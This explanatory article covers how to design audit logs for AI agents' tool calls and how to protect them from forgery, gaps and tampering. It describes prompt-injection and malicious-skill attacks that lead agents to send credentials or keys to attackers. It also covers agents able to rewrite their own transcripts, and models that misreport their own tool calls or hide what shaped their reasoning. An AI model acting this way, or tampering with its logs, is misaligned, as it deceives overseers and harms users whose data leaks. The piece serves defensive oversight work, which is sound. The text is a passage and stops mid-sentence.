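# Audit logs of AI agent tool calls, and how to keep model-written text from forging them

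## What is an audit trail of an agent's tool calls?

An audit trail is a record of who did what, when, with what authority and with what result, which an organisation keeps so that other people can rely on it later. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call tools, such as a function that sends an email or edits a database, and read the results. Each tool call may change something outside the conversation, often with nobody watching, so somebody may later need to know which calls took place, on whose behalf, and what they did.

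*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the underlying principle auditability, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. An ordered list of events is enough to reconstruct what the agent did, but verification is harder because it also requires a reason to believe the list.

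Many agents do not yet meet that standard. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) covers power grids, robots and drones, communication networks, and vehicles. It argues that power-system agents should move from simple traces of tool calls to audit trails that link the user's request, the calls, any human approval and the final action in one recoverable chain. Rules for vehicle software already require such traceability. The paper finds no equivalent for agents in the other three fields, and predicts that the first requirement to cover them all will probably come only after an incident.

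The running example is an office assistant that works for a user called Alice. It has two tools. `read_file` returns the text of a file, and `send_email` sends a message from Alice's account. This morning, in a conversation with the session identifier s-17, Alice asks the assistant to email Bob the minutes of Monday's meeting, which takes one call to each tool.

### One tool call, from text to result

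The model only produces text and cannot open a file or reach a mail server. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." An ordinary program called the harness reads the model's output, runs the tools and returns the results.

The harness first sends the model Alice's message and a description of the two tools, which includes each tool's name, its purpose, and a schema listing its arguments. The model calls `read_file`, receives the minutes, and then writes text that requests the email. The format of that text depends on the model. The documentation of pymllm, a software library with a parser for such output, lists three formats. Two of them put a small JSON object between a pair of tags (JSON is a common text format for named values). The format for Llama 3 models opens with a special marker instead, and labels the arguments "parameters".

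A parser then turns the text into a name and a set of arguments that the harness can use:

```json
{"id": "call_2", "name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "bob@example.com", "body": "Minutes of Monday's meeting ..."}}
```

vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the manual for a widely used program that serves open models, describes several modes for tool calls. If the developer forces a call to a particular function, the software constrains the model's output so that the arguments must fit the schema. In automatic mode, the model decides whether to call anything and generates text freely. The parser then extracts whatever calls it can find, so the arguments may be malformed. The harness therefore receives a string that the model chose, and can't assume it is a sensible request.

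Next the harness checks whether a tool of that name exists, whether the arguments fit, whether Alice's assistant may write to this address, and whether she has to approve the message first. If the call passes these checks, the harness runs `send_email` with Alice's mail credentials and returns the result to the model under the call's identifier. OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* both use this identifier to match results to requests, which is necessary because one response may contain several calls. The model then either requests another tool or writes its answer to Alice.

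The model receives only the tool's schema and whatever the harness sends back. Suppose the mail server queues Alice's message, `send_email` returns "sent", and the server later discards the message. The model will tell Alice that Bob has the minutes, and nothing in the conversation will show that the message was discarded.

Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own machines, so calls to them bypass the harness. One request from the application can trigger several searches or executions before any response comes back. The harness can record these calls only afterwards, from what Anthropic returns.

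### Tools on other people's servers

Alice's two tools could be functions inside the harness, but tools often come from third parties and usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its documentation describes it as an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. According to Forkast's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Anthropic introduced it on 25 November 2024, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. The July 2026 release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits.

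A server offers tools, and a client inside the AI application uses them. The client sends a `tools/list` request and gets back their names, descriptions and schemas. When the model selects a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and replies. If Alice's company bought its mail tool from a vendor, the code that sends her email runs on the vendor's machine, so her own harness can record only the request and the reply.

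The protocol does little for the audit trail by itself. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has one line on the subject, which recommends that clients "log tool usage for audit purposes" but does not require it or list the fields to record. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the July version removed sessions and the header that carried a session identifier, so the harness has to supply a value like s-17. Request numbers cannot replace that identifier, and they do not give a reliable count of calls either. When a server needs more input before it can finish, the client repeats the request under a new number, and when a connection breaks midway, the client must also send a new request. One decision by the model can therefore reach the mail vendor as two requests with different numbers, and somebody who counts requests might conclude that Alice's assistant tried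 to send two emails.

### Four records of the same email

Software that runs an agent may produce several kinds of record, and people call most of them "the logs". Here is what four of them might contain about Alice's email.

| Record | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Debugging log | "mail server timed out, retrying" |
| Performance trace | `send_email` took 1,840 ms, within a request that took 9 seconds |
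| Transcript | Alice's request, the call with Bob's address and the full minutes, the result "sent" |
| Audit trail | Session s-17, user Alice, `send_email` to bob@example.com, permitted by her mail policy, mail server accepted it at 09:14:07 |

A debugging log is for the developers who maintain the software. It records whatever a programmer thought would help when something broke, and leaves out most of what went well. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such data, defines logs broadly as any telemetry that goes through a log pipeline. This definition doesn't require a log to include every event or an entry to name the person on whose behalf the software acted. Log messages are sometimes even off by default. Under the July version of MCP, a server must not send the client log messages about a request unless that request set a log level.

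Engineers use a performance trace to find out why the assistant is slow or expensive. It consists of spans, each a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a span for a call to a model that generates a response or requests a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) but makes the chat history opt-in. Many systems also keep only a sample of their traces, and Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Logs* describes a flag on each log record that indicates whether its trace was in the sample. A sample of one trace in ten is enough to measure delay, but it has a nine-in-ten chance of missing the trace that would show whether a particular email was sent.

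The transcript is the full text that passed between user, model and tools in one run. A sample in OpenTelemetry's documentation contains a user's question about the weather in Paris, the model's tool call, and the tool's response under the same identifier. Developers and safety researchers read transcripts to understand why an agent behaved as it did, and transcripts are by far the best record for that purpose. If the file with the minutes had contained a planted line telling the assistant to copy the message to an outside address, the transcript would include that line. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction.

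But a transcript records only the conversation. Choubey (2026), in *AI agent observability for the tool layer*, gives the example of an expired access token. The model writes a valid call, the outside service rejects it with an authentication error, and the model-side record shows only the valid call. The transcript may also omit which account the harness used and whether anyone approved the call. Choubey writes for Composio, which sells tool-layer logging, so he has an interest in pointing out this gap, but the example is sound.

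Security officers, auditors, customers with complaints, and investigators after an incident read the audit trail. They did not build the system and have no particular reason to trust the people who did. For these readers, refused calls matter as much as completed ones because, as Choubey points out, a log of only successful calls cannot show an auditor that the access controls ever stopped anything. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of corporate security, says that compliance also requires such a log to be append-only, meaning that entries can be added but never changed or deleted.

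An audit trail can omit timings and token counts, but there is no agreement on whether it can omit the content of calls or the agent's reasons for making them. Choubey's article opens with a security team asking "what exactly did they send?", but the team could not find out from Composio's own audit records, which keep the action, the outcome, the status code and a reference to the credential, but not the data itself. The article also credits tool-layer logging with "exact payloads", which is inconsistent with those records. Omitting the data is reasonable, because a log containing everybody's emails would attract thieves. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a paper on software design for agents, argues that the trail should record why the agent acted as well as what it did. Any such explanation comes from the model, so it is evidence of what the model wrote but only weak evidence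 of why the agent acted.

In practice these records overlap, and one database may hold several. Microsoft sells an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems, and the company's *Audit Agent Actions* describes nine types of event that all go into the same table. The table includes tool calls, recorded as paired start and end entries with a shared identifier, as well as human approvals and token counts. Every event also carries the identifiers of a performance trace. A mixed table can still serve as an audit trail if an outsider can rely on it having an entry for every relevant event, on every entry reporting something that happened, and on the entries being unchanged since the system first wrote them.

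### Three ways to fail

Each of those expectations can break separately.

An audit trail may lack an event because logging was turned off or because the entry was lost before it reached storage. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the manual for an agent platform, says that audit logging is on by default but that one environment variable turns it off, even if the configuration file enables it. The platform then still enforces its access rules but records no audit events. One exporter of audit events on pkg.go.dev, the public index of Go packages, never makes the application wait, and discards events when its queue is full. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.4.0*, which defines how telemetry is sent, requires the sender to drop data that the receiver has permanently rejected, and recommends that it keep a count of what it dropped.

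These choices are sensible for performance data, since a web shop should not stop selling because its monitoring is down. For an audit trail, the harness should instead record calls at a point that every call must pass, write each record before the tool runs, and, for tools that matter, refuse the call if it cannot write the record. Alice's email would then wait until the log was working again, and such delays are the reason many systems choose otherwise.

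The log may also gain a false entry. OpenAI's sample code handles two tools, one of them `send_email`, and for any other name it raises an error containing "Unknown function:" followed by the name, which the model chose. If a harness writes that error unencoded into a plain-text log, a name containing a line break and suitable text can produce what looks like a separate entry, such as a record of Alice approving a message she never saw. This is called log forging, and more complete logging doesn't prevent it, because the harness recorded the string exactly as received. The harness can prevent it by encoding the string, which means rewriting it reversibly so that none of its characters can be mistaken for part of the log's structure.

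Finally, somebody may change or delete a true entry later. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who takes over an agent and then erases the evidence. The paper notes that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards institute, lists the integrity of audit trails as a gap, and calls for logging that agent systems cannot tamper with. The remedy is storage that only accepts additions, combined with a tamper-evident format in which each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changes can be detected.

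None of these remedies can replace another. A chain of fingerprints protects a forged entry just as well as a genuine one, and encoding cannot restore an entry that an exporter discarded. If Alice's email to Bob is missing from the log of session s-17, an investigator cannot tell from the gap alone whether the harness never recorded the call or somebody removed the entry. Removing an entry from the middle of a fingerprinted log breaks the chain, but if the system never recorded the event, the chain stays intact and the log passes every check.

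## What should each record contain?

Encoding and fingerprints protect only what the harness wrote down. If the entry for Alice's email has no field for the user, an investigator can't tell from it whose request led to the email. Developers have to choose the fields before anything goes wrong, and must guess what a stranger will want to know about a call months later.

The simpler of the assistant's two calls reads the minutes of Monday's meeting. A harness could write the following two records for this call, one just before running `read_file` and one after the tool returns.

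```json
{
  "schema": "audit-1",
  "record_id": "r-0041",
  "phase": "before",
  "seq": 1,
  "time": "2026-10-06T09:13:58.204Z",
  "session_id": "s-17",
  "call_id": "c-1",
  "attempt": 1,
  "prior_results": [],
  "user": "alice",
  "agent": {"id": "office-assistant", "version": "3.2.0"},
  "model": {"requested": "example-model",
            "answered": "example-model-2026-08-14"},
  "model_request": {"provider_call_id": "call_1",
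                    "name": "read_file",
                    "arguments": {"path": "minutes/2026-10-05.txt"}},
  "raw_output": "blob-87",
  "tool": {"name": "read_file",
           "version": "1.4.2",
           "definitions": "tools-v12",
           "arguments": {"path": "/home/alice/minutes/2026-10-05.txt"}},
  "permission": {"credential": "alice-files-readonly",
                 "policy": "file-access-v7",
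                 "decision": "allowed",
                 "approved_by": null}
}
```

```json
{
  "schema": "audit-1",
  "record_id": "r-0042",
  "phase": "after",
  "seq": 2,
  "time": "2026-10-06T09:13:58.219Z",
  "session_id": "s-17",
  "call_id": "c-1",
  "attempt": 1,
  "before_record": "r-0041",
  "tool": {"name": "read_file", "version": "1.4.2"},
  "outcome": "completed",
  "error": null,
  "duration_ms": 12,
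  "result": {"bytes": 2310, "content": "blob-88"}
}
```

The field names are made up for this example, and a structured log would put each record on a single line. The "blob" values point to text in a separate store that fewer people can open.

### From the user to the result

The harness takes `user` from Alice's login, because anyone can type "this is Alice" into a conversation. One name is enough here, but other calls involve more parties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. If Alice's assistant handed the email to a sub-agent with its own account, a record that named only that account could not be traced to her. The record should then list every link from Alice to the sub-agent.

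`agent` identifies the version of the harness and its instructions, while `model` identifies the language model. These need separate fields because either can change without the other. The record should also separate the model that the application requested from the model that answered. OpenTelemetry has a field for each, with `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as sample values. Someone who suspects that a new model version changed the agent's behaviour needs the more specific name. The provider's name is less reliable because several companies offer models through OpenAI's interface, and the software that makes the request may not be able to identify whose model it is calling.

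The tool's name appears twice in the before-record. `model_request` holds the name the model wrote, and `tool` holds the name of the function the harness ran. They should match, and an investigator should be able to see at once when they don't. The arguments appear twice for the same reason. The model asked for a path relative to Alice's folder, and the harness turned it into a full path before opening the file.

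A version number matters most for tools on other people's servers, since a vendor can change a tool without telling Alice's company. The tool's description matters too, because the model relied on it to choose the tool. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, reports that poisoned tool descriptions can induce unsafe or covert behaviour. OpenTelemetry recommends against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. The harness can save space by storing each set of definitions once and referring to it by a label, here `tools-v12`.

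`permission` names the credential the harness used, without including the credential itself, and the version of the policy that allowed the call. *Authorization Architectures* stresses that the two are different, since an agent may hold a valid credential and still have no authority to use it for a given person and task. Reading the minutes needed no approval, so `approved_by` is empty. If Alice had to approve the email, the record should include when she approved it and exactly what the harness showed her, because a click on "Send email to Bob?" is poor evidence that she agreed to a message body she never saw.

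In the after-record, "completed" means only that the tool returned without an error, so it would not show that Bob received the email.

`prior_results` lists the earlier calls whose results the model had when it made this one. It is empty for the first call, and for the email it would contain `c-1`. If the model requests several calls in one response, none of them can depend on another's result, so none appears in another's list, even though the log has to put them in some order. The field can't show which of the earlier results influenced the model.

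Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which such a link would help. A developer asks a coding agent to summarise the issues users have filed about a project. Hidden instructions in one issue lead the agent to read the developer's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Nobody notices for days because the log shows only tool calls, and coding agents routinely read files and make web requests. An investigator would have reason to worry only after seeing that the credentials were among the tool results the model had when it made the request.

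### Identifiers and times

Every value that joins or orders records must come from ordinary software. In the example, the harness generates `record_id`, `call_id` and `seq`, takes `session_id` from the server that manages Alice's session, and reads `time` from the machine's clock. The model supplies none of these values, although it could easily write text that looks like them.

A language model has no clock, so any time it writes is a guess that fits the surrounding text, unless the harness puts the time into its input. Wrong identifiers are more dangerous than wrong times because they also damage the records of other calls. If the harness accepted a session identifier from the model and the model wrote s-16, the file access would appear in someone else's history instead of Alice's. An attacker could cause this by planting an instruction in a file that the model reads. If the model used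 one call identifier twice, an investigator could easily attach the wrong result to a call.

The harness needs the provider's identifier, `call_1`, to return the result to the model, so it keeps that value in a separate field. It should copy the value programmatically, never by retyping. In OpenTelemetry's sample conversation, the identifier in the tool's response has a stray space before it, so an exact string comparison would fail to match the response to its call.

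*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for agent logs that requires synchronised clocks and an alert when one drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. It also requires that no record in a session have an earlier time than the one before it. This rule catches some crude forgeries, but a harness that is working correctly can also break it, because synchronisation sometimes sets a fast clock back. The sequence number `seq` avoids this problem because the harness increases it by one for each record in the session, regardless of the clock. Investigators can use `seq` to order the records and timestamps for other questions about timing.

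Some numbers that look like measurements are the model's opinion. Sharif's format has optional fields for the agent's own assessment of risk, its confidence, and how many alternatives it considered. In the sample log, an agent approves a payment with a confidence of 0.97 after considering two alternatives. Unless separate software calculated those figures, the model wrote them, and they belong under a heading like `model_request` with everything else it wrote.

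### Why one record per call is not enough

If the harness writes one record before each call and another after the tool returns, an investigator can see which calls were attempted and what result, if any, came back. With only the later record, a crash just after the mail server accepted Alice's message would leave the log with no trace of an email that Bob had received. With only the earlier one, the log would show every attempt but not which ones worked.

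| Records in the log | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|
| Before (allowed) and after (completed) | The tool ran and reported success |
| Before (allowed) and after (failed or timed out) | The tool reported an error or never answered; it may still have had an effect |
| Before (allowed) only | The call may have run; the tool's own records may settle it |
| Before (refused) only | The harness reported that it stopped the call |
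| After only | The before-record is missing, so the logging itself is at fault |

When a call times out, the mail server may have accepted the message even though its reply was lost. If so, a harness that retries the call will send Bob a second copy. The `attempt` field lets both tries share one `call_id`, so that nobody later mistakes them for two decisions by the model.

Sharif's first version, from March 2026, did not require any record to be written before the call. People who built software on it reported that a log could follow the format and still give no evidence that a policy check had ever stopped an action. The August version therefore added a compulsory field for whether the harness wrote the record before, during or after the action. It also requires a record from before execution for any decision to refuse an action or pass it to a human. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk,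 this requirement also covers any action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or hands work to another agent.

File reads are not on that list, but the attack that Chen and colleagues describe starts with one. Writing the pair for every call seems safer and needs little storage. Sharif estimates that a record takes 500 to 2,000 bytes, so an agent that produces 10,000 records a day would fill at most about 20 megabytes daily.

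The August version also shows how easily the two records get mixed up. Its sample log marks the record of a sanctions check as written before execution, yet the record includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which could only be known afterward. The log also uses "success" both for an action that the policy allowed, in a before-record, and for one that worked, in an after-record. Someone searching for successful payments would have to know the difference. The pair above avoids this problem by using separate fields, `decision` and `outcome`.

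A before-record does not by itself prove that a decision came before the action, although Sharif writes that it does. A careless or dishonest program could write both records at the end and label one of them "before". The format forbids this, but a reader can't detect it from the label. The evidence is much stronger if the harness can't run the tool until the log confirms that it has stored the before-record.

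The log should include refused calls, and not only to prove that the controls work. If the assistant tries to read ten files outside Alice's folder and the harness refuses every time, no harm is done, but somebody should find out what the assistant read just before the first attempt. Each record should also give the reason for the refusal. Sharif offers nine standard codes, including `CAPABILITY_NOT_GRANTED` for a missing permission and `ACTION_UNKNOWN` for an action that the agent isn't registered to take. If the tool is unknown, the model may have made up its name, so the harness has to encode the name before logging it.

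If the model writes malformed JSON, the parser may find no tool name or arguments. The harness should still record the failed call, with those fields empty and a pointer to the unparsed text. Otherwise an agent that spent an hour producing broken requests would appear to have been idle.

### Four published lists of fields

No standard for agents' audit records is generally accepted yet. Sharif's format is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, is its only author. The task force has not adopted the draft, and this version expires in February 2027. Chen and colleagues give an example record for a single `read_file` call and warn that it is not ready for deployment. OpenTelemetry's conventions have much wider backing, but they are meant for monitoring rather than audit.

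The oldest of the four, NIST SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security controls that was not written for agents. Its control AU-3 requires an audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved.

| | Sharif | OpenTelemetry (model-call span and tool-call fields) | Chen and colleagues | AU-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
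| Who asked | No field for the user | No user field in the span | `user_id` | Identity of those involved |
| Agent and model | `agent_id`, `agent_version`; `model_id` optional | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | `agent_version`, `agent_model` | Source of the event |
| Tool | `tool_name`; `tool_version` optional | Full definitions opt-in | `server`, `tool_name` | Type of event, things involved |
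| Arguments | Hash only | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Full text and hash | Not listed |
| Permission | `policy_ref`, `deny_reasons`, both optional | No field in the span | Policy name, version and decision | Not listed |
| Result | `outcome`, `response_hash` | `error.type` if the operation failed | Status, size and hash of output | Outcome |
| Earlier call | `parent_record_id` | `gen_ai.conversation.id`, parent span | Plan step, flow of data between steps | Not listed |
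| Before and after | `record_phase` | One span for the whole operation | One record | Not listed |

The biggest omission in Sharif's draft is a field for the person who made the request. It has fields for a human operator who overrides the agent and for the person or system to whom the agent passes a decision. The format requires a "trust level" in every record, but it takes the definition from another of Sharif's proposals, so the value means little to anyone who hasn't adopted both. The link between calls is also weak, because `parent_record_id` points to the record immediately before it, which shows order but not which results the model had when it made each call.

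The draft also forbids raw arguments and results in the record, which keeps only their hashes, or short fingerprints of the data. An investigator who already has a copy of the minutes can use the hash to confirm that the assistant sent that exact text, but without a copy there is no practical way to find out what it sent. Sharif allows developers to keep the data in a separate system linked by the record's identifier, as the "blob" values do in the example. Without such a store, most people who consult the audit trail will not find what they need.

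In their commentary, Chen and colleagues recommend hashes in place of raw content, but their sample record contains the file's path in plain text next to its hash. This is probably the right choice for a path, because it is short, rarely secret, and the first thing anybody will ask about. Of the four records, theirs has the most detail on permission, including how much time remained before the agent's right to use the tool expired. But it combines the policy decision and the result, so the harness can't complete the record until the call is over.

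A developer who uses OpenTelemetry's names should expect them to change. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.41 required the name of a tool-execution span to include the tool's name. Software written for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep the old names until somebody switches it over. Two up-to-date programs may therefore use different names for the same fact, and a search for one name will miss records that use the other. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not published an official release from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains the old page. The example includes a `schema`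 field because the names change between versions.

OpenTelemetry also leaves out most of the content by default. Developers must opt in to record the chat history, system instructions and tool definitions, and the documentation warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for a tool call's identifier and arguments, but with default settings the model-call span records the model's name and token counts without the arguments.

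AU-3 is the least demanding. A record that Alice's assistant successfully sent an email through the mail server at 09:14 arguably meets all six of AU-3's requirements, but it would be the same whether the assistant had sent Bob the minutes or the payroll. AU-3 works well as a minimum, and an agent's records should add at least the arguments, the policy decision and the link to earlier calls.

### Keeping the model's own output

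A parsed call is the harness's interpretation of what the model wrote. People rarely need the original text, but *GPT-5.5 claims it's trying to call a certain tool*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a case where it would have been very useful.

The developers were running GPT-5.5 in a harness they had built. According to the model's output, it was trying to run a shell command with a tool called `ci_exec`, but the harness kept running a different tool, `crawl`. The shell command was in `crawl`'s `seed_url` argument, which should contain a web address. This happened repeatedly for some users, but the developers could not reproduce it reliably.

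Either the model had generated a call to `crawl` and then text denying it, or the harness had garbled the call. The second explanation was conceivable because the API sends a response in small pieces, and each piece of a tool call has an index number that shows which call it belongs to. If two calls arrived under the same number, the harness could join their pieces wrongly and end up with the wrong tool name.

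The developers think, with good reason, that the model asked for `crawl`. The two tools use different argument names, `command` and `seed_url`. A mix-up of pieces might corrupt the tool's name, but it would not also rename the argument and leave valid JSON. If the argument had kept its old name, the harness's validator would have rejected the call.

The developers could not check this directly. To save storage and protect privacy, they had logged the parsed calls but not the pieces as they arrived. One reply on the forum told them, "Your API call history is the truth, not an interview with the AI." The advice about interviews is sound, but their history was produced by the code they suspected, so it could not rule out a fault in that code.

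In the example, `raw_output` points to the response exactly as the harness received it, before parsing. For a streamed response, that includes every piece, in order, with its index. A saved stream would have shown the developers whether the name `crawl` came from the API or from their own code. It might not have fully ruled out the model as the cause, because OpenAI's software also turns the model's text into structured calls before sending them, and customers can't see that step. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can also save the text that the model generated.

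Raw output is bulky and may contain anything users typed, so the developers' reluctance to keep it is understandable. A harness could keep it briefly, and longer when a call fails validation or a user complains. That would probably have been enough here, since users were complaining.

### Should the record include the model's reasons?

Many models write out some reasoning before they request a tool, and developers disagree about whether the audit trail should include it. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* recommends that the trail include why the agent acted. Chen and colleagues' sample record partly does this with a sentence about the purpose of the step, which is to read a project file and find out which testing software the project uses. The record also includes the number of times the agent has changed its plan since the user approved it.

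A stated purpose can save an investigator a lot of time. In the attack on the coding agent, the calls alone show that the agent read the credentials and then made a web request. If the agent had also written that it was following steps listed in one of the issues, the investigator would know which issue to open. A stated purpose also helps with innocent mistakes. If Alice's assistant sends last month's minutes, a note that it was looking for "the most recent file in the folder" points to the likely fault.

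The model's account of a call may be false. If GPT-5.5 requested `crawl`, as the evidence suggests, it misdescribed its own call almost immediately afterwards, and a log built on that description would have named a tool that never ran. Reasoning written before a call is not necessarily more reliable. In experiments where researchers slipped a hint about the answer into a question, models often used the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. An attacker who can plant instructions in a file can also plant an innocent-sounding explanation.

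Sometimes there is no reasoning to record. According to the same forum reply, developers who want tool calls through the Chat Completions interface have to switch off the model's reasoning. A compulsory field for reasons would then push them to ask the model for an explanation after the fact, which is the weakest kind.

Sharif proposes storing a hash of the reasoning instead of the text. This protects privacy, and if somebody has kept the text elsewhere, the hash can show whether it has changed since. But the hash doesn't reveal the purpose of the call, which was the reason for recording the reasoning, or show whether the reasoning was true.

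It seems better to keep the model's stated reason than to leave it out, provided that the harness never uses it to fill in the tool, the arguments, the permission or the outcome. The harness can save it with the raw output under a label such as `stated_reason`. An investigator can then treat it as a claim that may be mistaken and check it against what the harness ran.

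## Where should the record be made?

An investigator can use the harness's record to catch a false claim by the model, but only if the harness recorded everything important and the agent could not change the record later. Either condition can fail, because a script the agent starts may do things that never pass through the harness, and an agent with a command line may be able to edit the harness's files. Other parts of the system can record the same events, and each place where a record is made is called a capture point.

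| Capture point | What it records | What it leaves out | Can the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own account | Stated plans and reasons | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong | Yes, the model writes it |
| Harness | User, session, calls, policy decisions, results | What a tool or script does internally | Yes, if a tool can write to the harness's files |
| Gateway between agent and tools | Requests that pass through it, and the replies | Calls by another route, local commands | Not normally, if it runs on another machine |
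| Tool server | What the tool received and did | Other tools, and usually the user and session | Not normally, if it runs on another machine |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The user's request, the content of encrypted traffic | Only with administrator rights |
| Network or cloud account | Hosts contacted, or changes made under the account | Local actions, and which agent acted if several share an account | Only if its credentials cover the logging settings |

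### From the model to the tool server

The model's own account is the weakest of these records. The test framework in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses evidence only from channels that agents cannot manipulate, which excludes their reports about themselves.

The harness is the best single place to record a call, because the user's identity, the model's request, the policy decision and the result all pass through it. But developers often record too little there. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which researchers used a program to check existing agent logs against policies. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

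Whether an agent can alter the harness's record depends on its tools. Alice's assistant can only read files and send emails, so it cannot edit a log. Coding agents usually have a shell, which lets them run almost any command. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In the mode that skips approval prompts, Claude Code and Codex CLI let the agent rewrite its own transcript. Gemini CLI blocked the edit only because it filters out a certain kind of shell syntax, so a differently written command might have worked. When the researchers added a forged entry to a saved transcript and resumed the session, all three programs passed the entry to the model as a message from the user in every run (eight per program).

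*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple JSON log that a malicious tool can overwrite, and recommends giving write access only to the agent's runtime. This restriction won't help if the harness and its shell commands run under the same user account, since the operating system gives both the same rights. The harness should send its records to a different account or, better, a different machine.

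A gateway is a separate program that passes requests from the harness to the tools. hoop.dev's *Audit trail for tool-using agent* argues for recording there because an agent can "shape, skip, or overwrite" a log in its own process. The company develops such a gateway, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the experiments by Li and colleagues support its point. The gateway's log is complete only if every call must pass through it. If the password for the mail server is on Alice's machine, a script can send an email without going through the gateway, so the gateway should hold the password instead.

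The tool server is closest to the effect. In the earlier example where the mail server queued Alice's message and later discarded it, only the mail server's own log would show that Bob never got the minutes. But tool servers often record little about the caller. Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* describes the audit log of an MCP server for the company's security products. The log is off by default and, when enabled, gets two lines per call. The first gives the tool's name and arguments. The second gives the name again, how long the call took, and either a short summary of the result or the error. Neither line identifies the user or session, and no call identifier links the two, so if two agents call the same tool at the same moment, a reader can't tell which result belongs to which call.

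### One shell call, many actions

Suppose Alice's company gives the assistant a third tool, `run_command`, which runs shell commands on the machine that holds her files. Alice asks for an overview of the last ten meetings. The model finds a script called `overview.sh` in her folder and calls `run_command` to run it. The harness writes its usual two records, which show that the policy allowed `sh overview.sh` and that the command completed without an error.

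The operating system could record the same call as follows, in simplified form:

```text
09:31:02.114  process 5210 (parent 4988)  start    sh overview.sh
09:31:02.131  process 5211 (parent 5210)  start    python3 collect.py
09:31:02.167  process 5211                open     minutes/2026-08-03.txt
              ... nine more files from the same folder ...
09:31:02.181  process 5211                connect  203.0.113.7:443
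```

The harness recorded one call, and the operating system recorded two programs, ten files and a connection to an outside address. The script may have used a harmless translation service, or it may have sent ten sets of minutes to a stranger. The operating system's record doesn't show which, because it includes the process opening the files and then making a connection, but not what the process sent. It also contains nothing about Alice or her request. The real log would be much longer, since Python opens many files of its own when it starts.

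In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) found the same difference in real runs. They ran coding agents in isolated virtual machines and recorded system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. In one run, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Its transcript contained a single action that looked up seven titles, but the system-call record showed 35 connections to the reference database.

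They also describe an attack in which a skill, a package of instructions and scripts for an agent, tells the agent to refresh a cache. The script that does this also uploads the user's private keys. The transcript contains one successful command, but the system calls show a program opening a key file and then connecting to the attacker's server.

A fuller record doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an attack. When Bühler and colleagues tested five kinds of malicious script, the agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and their rules flagged 14 of those. In each of the other four, the script had added an attacker's address to a code repository's settings. The agent was allowed to write in the folder containing those settings, so no rule matched.

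A less demanding method is to intercept individual commands. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) places small substitute programs in front of commands such as `rm`, `git` and `curl`, and combines their records with the agent's own event stream in one format. This would catch a script that deletes a file with `rm`, but would miss a Python program that deletes the file without calling `rm`.

### Joining the two levels

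An investigator with both logs still has to work out which system events belong to which tool call. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025) does this without changing the agent. Its program uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the core of the operating system. One part attaches to the encryption library and reads the messages between the agent and its model in unencrypted form. The other records which programs start, which files they open and where they connect.

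AgentSight then links the two streams by checking whether a process descends from the agent's own process, whether an event followed a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the same text, such as a file name or web address, appears in both streams. In Alice's case, the command `sh overview.sh` would match on all three checks. The model never wrote the names of the ten files, so events involving those files would match only by descent and perhaps by time.

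These are good clues, but they don't "definitively establish causal relationships", as Zheng and colleagues claim. If an agent started two identical commands within the same half second, AgentSight could easily attribute the effects of one to the other. A cooperative harness can avoid the guesswork by starting each command in its own container, a sealed-off environment for running programs, and labeling the container with the `call_id`. A monitor that records the container with every event would then tie all ten file reads to the right call.

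Descent also fails when a script leaves a file for another program to pick up later. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by marking every file that the agent's processes write and every process that later reads one. In their test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated monitoring script then read it. An application-level trace did not connect the two scripts, while Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. However, it does not record network endpoints or some less common ways of reading files, and the marks on files disappear when the machine restarts.

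Several teams have measured how much this monitoring slows an agent down:

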